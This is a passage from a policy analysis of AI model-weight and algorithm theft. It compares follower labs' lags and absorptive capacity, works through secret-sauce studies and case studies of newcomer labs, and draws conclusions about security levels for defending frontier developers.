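Having many chips doesn't guarantee a short lag either. Amazon has far more than Moonshot, and American agencies did not name it among the companies that distilled American models, but its open-weight model was about three months further behind than Moonshot's. Google, which has some of the largest clusters in the world, was also trailing Anthropic and OpenAI in October 2026. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Google's Gemini 4 Argon had only matched Claude Fable 5.1, and that this was the closest Google had been to the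 lead since February.

Theft may account for some of the speed. Toner listed two thefts besides Linwei Ding's. In 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messages and took details of how the company develops its technology. In spring 2026 hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American developers. No public evidence links either theft to a particular model, and a follower could lag by four months with or without the stolen material.

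The lags limit how much theft can have achieved so far. If a Chinese developer had obtained and mastered a complete American recipe before release, it should have drawn level at some point, at least briefly. The gap has never fallen below four months on Epoch AI's index. It may have fallen below that on the Artificial Analysis index, where Kimi K3.1 Pro was only two months behind, but the two indices use different tests.

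### How much secret knowledge is left

Stealing an AI method helps a rival only if the rival doesn't already know it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series, that rivals would learn something new from stolen methods. He estimated that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result about threefold each year, with further gains from making models more useful. Leading laboratories had stopped publishing, so these gains would accumulate in secret. He expected American developers to be years ahead if they could keep their secrets, which he thought could be equivalent to having 10 to 100 times as much compute. Export controls on chips, by comparison, perhaps tripled the cost of compute for Chinese laboratories.

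Aschenbrenner also thought that developers would soon run out of useful text and need a new approach, such as reinforcement learning, and that a rival without that breakthrough would be stuck however many chips it bought. He predicted far more divergence between laboratories, between countries, and between closed and open models.

The new approach Aschenbrenner predicted has arrived, but developers mostly haven't diverged. If better methods triple effective compute each year, a seven-month lead is equivalent to having 1.9 times as much compute, and a four-month lead to 1.4 times. A tenfold advantage would take a lead of just over two years. Short lags alone don't easily refute Aschenbrenner's claim, because he wrote that China would most likely stay competitive through leaked secrets. But R1 appeared four months after o1 without any known theft, and o1 was the kind of breakthrough he thought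 secrecy could protect.

Shlegeris holds nearly the opposite view, that AI companies don't have much "secret sauce". His main evidence is that open-weight models are close behind closed ones despite less compute and worse data. He estimates that working inside a leading company would tell him about as much as seeing 2.5 months into the future. But that estimate concerns information useful for AI safety, and he considers algorithms the least important part of that information. He adds that distillation probably makes open developers' algorithms look better than they are.

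### What the data on 809 models show

The most systematic attempt to measure secret technique comes from Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*. The three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology collected the training compute of 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and their scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. They then fitted this equation:

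ln(y/(1 − y)) = β₀ + β · log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + remainder

Here y is a model's score, adjusted for guessing. The period term captures progress that all developers share. The developer term is the measure of secret sauce, meaning what one company does better than others with the same compute. The remainder covers differences between individual models. The estimate of β is 0.79, which means that ten times the compute would raise a model's score from 50 per cent to about 69 per cent.

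Scale accounts for 80 to 90 per cent of performance at the frontier. The best score rose from 30 per cent for Meta's Llama 2 to 85 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, a gain of 2.5 on the equation's left-hand side. Extra compute alone would have added 2.9. Shared progress added 0.7 and the developers' own technique added 0.3. But GPT-4.5 lost 1.3 because it used its compute less efficiently than OpenAI's other models.

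Technique matters much more for smaller models. The compute a major developer needed to score 15 per cent fell 50-fold, with shared progress and proprietary technique contributing about equally. Some developers used compute up to 61 times as efficiently as small companies did. Stolen techniques might therefore help a thief who wants a cheap, competent model more than one who wants the best model in the world.

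The result for the frontier depends on compute figures that companies don't publish. Mertens and colleagues put GPT-4.5 at about 4 × 10²⁷ operations, or 5,000 times Llama 2. Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's chips and training time implies at most 1.4 × 10²⁷, assuming every chip ran at its full 16-bit speed. At 30 per cent of that speed, GPT-4.5 would have used 120 to 540 times as much compute as Llama 2. With the same β, that increase would explain 1.6 to 2.2 of the 2.5 points instead of all of them. Scale would still be the largest factor, but technique would explain more.

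The data also provide little evidence about the companies that thieves would most like to rob. The developer term implies that OpenAI is about ten times as efficient as a small developer, but the margin of error runs from one-fifth as efficient to more than 500 times as efficient. The term also includes good data, engineering skill and the use of stronger models as teachers, not just secret algorithms. The researchers left out reasoning models because they couldn't count the compute those models use while answering. When they added ten, including o1, scale accounted for less of the progress at the frontier, though it was still the main driver.

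### Anthropic's account of its own progress

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress had been the main source of capability growth in recent years. He added that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and that public estimates were typically too high. Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, made the same points that day, according to 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026). The Taiwanese newspaper notes that Anthropic hasn't said which new algorithms it used or how much each one contributed.

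Vladimir Nesov wrote in a reply on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that Anthropic's largest models may well have used more than 10²⁶ operations. He guessed that the methods Anthropic introduced in 2026 are worth roughly a threefold increase in compute.

Anthropic behaves as if it has secrets worth keeping. When the evaluation group METR assessed how much AI was speeding up the company's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company as saying it removed information that "could accelerate other AI developers". But redaction takes almost no effort, so the company would probably remove a minor trick as readily as a major breakthrough.

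### Where these accounts really conflict

Kaplan and the MIT researchers disagree partly because they cover different periods. The MIT data end in March 2025 and exclude reasoning models, while much of the progress Kaplan describes came later, from large-scale reinforcement learning. The researchers' inputs may also be wrong in the way he says. If the estimates for one company's models are all three times too high, the equation will understate that company's efficiency by a factor of three.

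The MIT equation can also attribute gains to scale when they come from methods that help large models most, because it assumes that a method helps equally at every size. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a network design that improves efficiency 1.1-fold in a small training run and fourfold in one 100,000 times larger. The equation would count most of that fourfold gain as a benefit of compute.

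Developers also need compute to discover algorithms. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models the speed of progress as proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. In this model, a laboratory with equally good staff and a tenth of the leader's chips would improve its methods at about 35 per cent of the leader's speed. This reconciles much of what Kaplan and the MIT researchers say, and Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The need for compute also makes a stolen algorithm more valuable to a rival that is short of chips, because the victim has already run the experiments.

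Estimates of how much the followers don't know still conflict. If Anthropic's unpublished methods are worth a threefold increase in compute, they represent about a year of progress at the usual rate. Yet Moonshot, with far fewer chips, released a model that was two months behind. Shlegeris would infer that Moonshot had found most of the methods itself, while Aschenbrenner would suspect that they had leaked. Aschenbrenner's explanation and Shlegeris's footnote about distillation both imply that the gap in knowledge is wider than the lag.

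The best test of whether followers know the methods or depend on distillation would be for American developers to stop selling access to their strongest models. Only those that depend on distillation would then fall further behind. The longer lag in cybersecurity may be an early sign of such dependence, since developers restrict access to those abilities more tightly than to most others. It may equally mean that open developers have put less work into them.

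## Which rivals can use which asset, and how quickly

Skilled AI developers follow the frontier at a distance of about four to seven months without any known theft, so stealing can save them only months. A rival that can't train a large model has much more to gain, provided it can use what it steals. Five kinds of rival cover most of the possibilities:

- A frontier developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, has the staff, the chips and recent experience of very large training runs.
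- A fast follower, such as DeepSeek or Moonshot, has equally good staff but perhaps a tenth of the compute.
- A rich newcomer is a government or company with money and chips but nobody who has trained a large model.
- An ordinary technology firm has good software engineers, some of whom have fine-tuned models, and a few million dollars to spend on rented chips.
- A small criminal or hobbyist group has one or two servers.

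The table gives an estimated time to usable capability, with the first bottleneck in brackets. For weights, usable capability means the model answers the thief's questions about as well as it answered the victim's. For a compact insight, it means a measurable improvement in a model the thief trains or adapts. For a full recipe, it means a finished model about as good as the victim's methods would produce with the thief's compute.

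| Rival | Model weights | Compact insight | Full training recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | 1 to 4 weeks (unfamiliar serving code) | 2 weeks to 4 months (may already know it) | 1 to 4 months (combining it with its own methods) |
| Fast follower | 1 to 4 weeks (serving code, especially on Huawei chips) | 3 weeks to 4 months (waiting for the next training run) | 5 to 8 months (skilled staff) |
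| Rich newcomer | Days to 3 months (engineers to run it) | No use until it trains models (nothing to improve) | 12 to 18 months if it hires a team, otherwise many years (experienced staff) |
| Ordinary technology firm | Days to 3 months (unfamiliar design) | 1 to 8 weeks for a post-training or serving method, otherwise no use (no pretraining run) | 10 months or more, for the post-training part only (experienced staff) |
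| Small group | Days to 4 weeks if public software supports the design, otherwise perhaps never (chips) | Days to weeks if it works on small models, otherwise no use (chips) | Never by itself (chips) |

The estimates rest on a few public cases and some assumptions, so the order of the cells is more reliable than the exact number of weeks.

### Where the times come from

Weights are quick to use because public software already contains most of the code needed to run them. Outside engineers could run DeepSeek's V4 on Nvidia chips on the day of its release. In July 2026 the American start-up Thinking Machines released Inkling, a model of about a trillion parameters, and Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* lists four public programs that supported it from the first day. A thief who steals a closed model with an unfamiliar design would not have this support. AMD's engineers took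 26 days to make V4 run well on their own chips, which is the basis for the upper limit of four weeks for rivals with good engineers. The three months allowed for other firms is an assumption, and is longer because they might first have to hire someone to write the missing code.

A small group can use stolen weights almost as fast as a frontier developer can, and it gains far more from them. Toner points out that someone who steals a model doesn't need the world-class team, the months of research or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into building it. A frontier developer has already invested all that in its own model, and it couldn't openly sell a competitor's.

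A rival may be able to reproduce or test a compact insight within weeks. Anthropic is rumoured to have reproduced OpenAI's reasoning technique in two weeks, and in the worked example a follower tested an optimiser trick in three. An insight about pretraining then has to wait for a new model, which takes about three more months to train. Post-training insights are faster to use. After R1's release, outside teams took between four days and two months to get its method working on smaller models.

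An ordinary software firm that already adapts models can use such an insight sooner than a government that has idle chips but no model training under way. Cognition, which sells an AI programming agent, trained its SWE-2.1 model by reinforcement learning on top of an open-weight model from Moonshot, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Models & labs*. A firm doing this kind of training could apply a better way of scoring answers immediately.

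A fast follower would need five to eight months to reproduce a full recipe. The lower figure is the 22 weeks it needed to rebuild a reinforcement-learning pipeline, and the upper figure adds a three-month pretraining run. A frontier developer would already have its own pipeline and would take only the parts it lacked. The same pipeline requires 440 person-weeks of work, so ten suitable engineers at an ordinary firm would need 44 weeks to build it. The firm could rent the chips for about $4 million, so a shortage of engineers would limit it more than computing would. A small group with one eight-chip server would need 29 years for the computing alone.

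AI agents could shorten the times in the table where staff are the bottleneck, if the thief has someone who can judge the agents' work. They would do little for a follower waiting three months for a training run to finish.

A fast follower gains little from a stolen recipe for a model already on sale, because it would need five to eight months to build a working copy and would probably have caught up in that time without the recipe.

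### Why recipe gains peak in the middle

A stolen training recipe should help moderately capable rivals most. The rivals best able to understand it already know much of what it contains, and those with the most to learn can absorb the least.

The illustrative formula for absorptive capacity can show where. Earlier it ignored the overlap between what the thief steals and what it already knows. Suppose instead that everything the thief knows, M, is also part of the victim's stock of knowledge, S. The thief can then learn only the difference:

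gain = M/(M + β) × (S − M)

The first factor rises with M and the second falls. Some algebra gives the value of M at which the gain is largest:

M = √(β² + βS) − β

With S at 500 and β at 100, the values used before for a recipe, a thief gains most when its own knowledge is about 145, or 29 per cent of the victim's. It then gains 210 units. If the recipe is harder to learn, this peak moves up, but it never passes half of the victim's knowledge. If the asset is very easy to use, as weights are, the peak moves almost to zero. The last column of the next table drops the assumption of complete overlap.

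| Thief's own research (M) | Gain from weights (β = 1) | Gain from a recipe (β = 100) | Gain from a recipe if half of the thief's knowledge is new to the victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 413 | 24 | 24 |
| 100 | 396 | 200 | 225 |
| 250 | 249 | 179 | 268 |
| 450 | 50 | 41 | 225 |

The formula is only an illustration, and it probably flatters the weakest thief, whose 24 units may not be enough to produce any model.

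A stolen technique can be worth little to a strong developer that has another way to get the same result. DeepSeek's V3 balances the load on its experts by adjusting a number for each one, instead of using the usual penalty in the training objective. Microsoft compared the two approaches when it built its own model from scratch. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) reports that an older kind of penalty worked about as well, as long as the load was measured across the whole batch of text and not separately on each group of chips. If DeepSeek had kept its method secret and Microsoft had stolen it, Microsoft would have gained almost nothing, while a team that knew neither method would have gained a good deal.

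The East German evidence covers only the rising half of the curve. Spying brought larger gains in industries whose productivity was closer to West Germany's, but even the closest industry was on average about a fifth less productive than its West German counterpart. Nobody has comparable data on thieves that were nearly as productive as their victims.

### When a leading developer gains most

The argument that mid-level thieves gain the most fails if strong developers know different things. In that case, shown in the last column of the table, a thief with 450 units of research gains 225 instead of 41, the same as a thief with 100 units.

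Epoch AI gives a reason to expect such differences. Developers with few chips have to take risks on unusual ideas that might save a lot of compute, while those with many chips tend to stay with proven methods because a failed bet on a huge training run is so expensive. A small developer may therefore have an insight that a much larger one lacks. Epoch AI also notes that the largest companies copy too, by studying open models and the academic literature.

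The formula can understate the value of a single missing insight because it adds up pieces of knowledge as though each were useful separately. A frontier developer that lacks only one decisive technique can use it within weeks of getting it. For example, a competitor of similar strength to OpenAI that had stolen the method behind o1 in late 2023 would already have had a suitable base model and enough chips to use it.

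Meta had enormous resources but was missing a great deal of know-how. It set up Meta Superintelligence Labs in June 2025 and then rebuilt its pretraining methods over nine months. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports that the new recipe reaches the same capabilities as its previous model, Llama 4 Maverick, with less than a tenth of the compute. If methods usually improve threefold a year, a tenfold gain is about two years of progress. Competitors probably already had much of the knowledge behind that gain. A stolen recipe might have brought some of it sooner, though Meta would still have had to fit the recipe to its own systems.

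Meta measured the saving by training a series of small models and extrapolating, so the figure for a full-sized model could be different. Llama 4 Maverick may also have been unusually easy to improve on. Still, the case shows that a developer can have chips and experience without being close to the best available methods. In the formula's terms, Meta seems to have been nearer the middle than its spending suggested.

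The same efficiency gain saves more money on a more expensive training run. A 1.2-fold improvement would save $100 million on a $600 million run, but less than $1 million on a run that cost as little as DeepSeek's V3. However, a method that works at a small scale may not work at a larger one. Microsoft's researchers found that the benefits of new designs and data often shrink as the compute budget grows, so before adopting a change they test it on a "ladder" of progressively larger models, which in full runs from 365 million parameters in use at a time to more than 35 billion. A frontier developer that stole an insight from a smaller company would have to test it at increasing scales too.

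### Selling the asset or pooling skills

A thief that can't use an asset may sell it to someone who can, a possibility Brass-Gershovich and colleagues raise for insights. So even if a small group could never use a stolen recipe itself, someone else might if the group passes it on.

Weights are the easiest asset to sell, because the seller can let a buyer query the model before paying. A compact insight is the hardest to sell, because the seller has to describe it to prove its worth, and the buyer then has it for free. A recipe falls in between. The seller can show a few files as a sample, but a small group may not know which files would impress an expert, and it can't answer questions about them.

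Delay also costs the seller money. If a group needs three months to find a buyer and a fast follower needs another five to reproduce the recipe, eight months have passed since the theft, which is longer than the follower's usual lag. Training data may keep its value better than a recipe. Toner thinks much of the data that hackers took from Mercor could probably help train advanced models. Hackers without a model to train could do little with such data except sell it or demand a ransom.

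A government can combine several firms' assets. The most useful combination joins a rich newcomer's chips with a fast follower's staff, because each firm supplies what the other lacks. Huawei and DeepSeek already have such an arrangement, and the Stasi did something similar when it delivered Western documents to the engineers at Carl Zeiss Jena who had asked for them.

Merging two fast followers achieves less. If each has done 100 units of research and their knowledge doesn't overlap, the merged company has 200 units, and its absorptive capacity rises from a half to two-thirds. It can then use a third more of what it steals, with twice the staff. If they know the same things, absorptive capacity doesn't rise at all. The merger also wouldn't solve their shortage of chips, since even the combined compute budgets of MiniMax and Z.ai are far smaller than Anthropic's. The companies would also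 have to share their best methods with a competitor, and a government can order this but can't easily check that they comply.

### Hiring a team

A rich newcomer can turn itself into something like a fast follower by recruiting. Several companies tried this in 2025 and 2026, though some had a large head start:

| Company | Starting point | Model | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | New chief AI scientist, December 2025 | Hy3 preview, April 2026 | 4 months |
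| Meta | New laboratory, June 2025 | Muse Spark, April 2026 | About 9 months |
| Reflection AI | Turn to frontier models, October 2025 | Beam 1.0, October 2026 | 12 months |
| Thinking Machines | Founding, February 2025 | Inkling, July 2026 | 17 months |
| Xiaomi | First language model, April 2025 | MiMo-V2.6-Pro, leading open-weight model in autumn 2026 | About 18 months |

Tencent, the Chinese internet company, was the fastest. Caixin Global (2026) reports that it put Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher, in charge of its language models and AI infrastructure on December 17, 2025. Tencent released its Hy3 model 127 days later. OODA Loop's *Tencent unveils first flagship AI model with former OpenAI researcher at helm* describes Hy3 as level with the best Chinese models but behind the American leaders. Tencent already had a model programme, money and customers, and Yao may have begun work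 before the announcement. But according to Tencent's *Hy3 preview*, Hy3 was the first model the company trained on its rebuilt infrastructure, so Yao's appointment as chief scientist wasn't the only change.

Meta also had chips and experience, and it spent heavily on people. The Next Web's *Meta's Muse Spark is here* (2026) reports that Meta paid $14.3 billion for a stake in the data company Scale AI, whose founder, Alexandr Wang, went on to lead the new laboratory. The resulting model, Muse Spark, led on some tests of health knowledge and image handling but fell short in programming and in long tasks that a model carries out by itself, according to *Life After Llama*.

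Reflection AI and Thinking Machines are closer to true newcomers, except that experienced researchers founded them. Two former DeepMind researchers started Reflection in 2024 and spent the first year on programming agents. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, dates Reflection's turn to frontier models to October 2025, when Reflection raised $2 billion. Reflection's staff grew from about 60 to about 230. Its Beam 1.0 model scored 30 on an index kept by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which ranked it tenth among open-weight models. The leader scored 46.

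Reflection trained Beam in under four weeks on modest compute, according to another FutureSearch page on the company's prospects. The rest of the year presumably went to hiring, preparing data, writing software and waiting for chips. The main cluster, which costs about $150 million a month to rent, only came online in June. A stolen recipe would have helped with some of this, mainly by settling what to build, but it wouldn't have brought the chips or the staff any sooner.

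Thinking Machines took longer. Mira Murati, a former OpenAI executive, founded it with other former OpenAI employees and raised $2 billion before releasing any product. *Murati's Thinking Machines releases first AI model for broad use* (Ghaffary, 2026) reported that the company said its first model, Inkling, was not the strongest available, open or closed. Several employees had left by then for companies such as Meta and OpenAI. A newcomer that gains absorptive capacity by hiring experienced people can lose it when they leave for rivals.

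The table's range of 12 to 18 months comes from these two cases. Neither company is known to have had a stolen recipe, so a thief might be faster. But a thief's new staff would have to learn someone else's code, and a government under sanctions might find it harder to recruit than a well-funded Californian start-up does. The range is based on the assumption that these effects roughly cancel out.

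Raschka notes that Thinking Machines also used other developers' open-weight models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, to write examples for the start of Inkling's post-training, before moving on to large-scale reinforcement learning. A newcomer could use stolen weights to generate such examples from a stronger model, with no company watching for suspicious traffic. A thief who takes only the weights can therefore make up for part of the missing recipe.

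The most striking case is Xiaomi, a Chinese phone maker that released its first large language model in April 2025. That November, Luo Fuli, a former DeepSeek researcher, confirmed in a social media post that she was leading its model team (Ngo, 2025, *Chinese AI prodigy Luo Fuli leaves DeepSeek for Xiaomi*). The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported that a later model, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, beat DeepSeek's V4-Pro on several tests. By autumn 2026, MiMo-V2.5-Pro's successor was the leading open-weight model, 16 points ahead of Reflection.

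Luo was not solely responsible for Xiaomi's progress, since the company had released a model months before her appointment became public. It also had the hardware. Pandaily's *Ex-DeepSeek Core Developer Luo Fuli Joins Xiaomi to Lead MiMo Team* (2025) mentions reports from late 2024 that Xiaomi was building a cluster of 10,000 chips while its founder tried to recruit her with a salary of tens of millions of yuan. A defender who classed Xiaomi as an ordinary technology firm in 2024 would have been wrong within two years.

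### What a defender can conclude

RAND's five security levels match five kinds of attacker, from an amateur with a few days and $1,000 to a government operation with a thousand experts and up to $1 billion. The levels rank attackers by their ability to break in, not by their ability to use what they take. A country with an excellent intelligence service may have no one who can train a model, and a start-up with brilliant researchers may have no means of theft except hiring.

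Developers have to protect weights from almost everyone, because even a small group can run them. Protecting recipes and insights matters most when the likely thief is a fast follower, a frontier competitor that has fallen behind, or a government that can pass the material to either. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a developer that protects its weights to the fourth security level and its insights to the second, because it thinks adversaries are more likely to target the weights. That choice is sensible against criminals but looks weak against a government that works with fast followers, since the second level is meant to stop lone professional hackers and other opportunists.

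Secrecy is most valuable before a release. Once a model is on sale, followers know that its method works and have begun to catch up, so the developer gains more by guarding ideas for its next model than the recipe for the last one. Records of failed experiments need the same protection as unreleased ideas.

A theft by a weak rival can still do harm. The thief can sell the recipe or hire people who understand it, and the developer often won't know who the thief was. A developer also needs basic security even if its most worrying rivals are sophisticated. The experts RAND consulted rated exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees as routes open even to the least capable attackers. Closing these gaps costs little and helps protect every asset from every kind of rival.

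Stricter measures are more burdensome. At RAND's fourth level, staff may work remotely only from approved locations, and the company restricts their foreign travel. If such rules slowed a developer's research by 10 per cent, it would lose about 1.2 months of progress over a year, out of a lead that may be only four months. The rules would protect the lead only if they delayed the follower by more than that. This calculation is different for weights, where the harm may come from a criminal group using the model and depends little on the length of the developer's lead.
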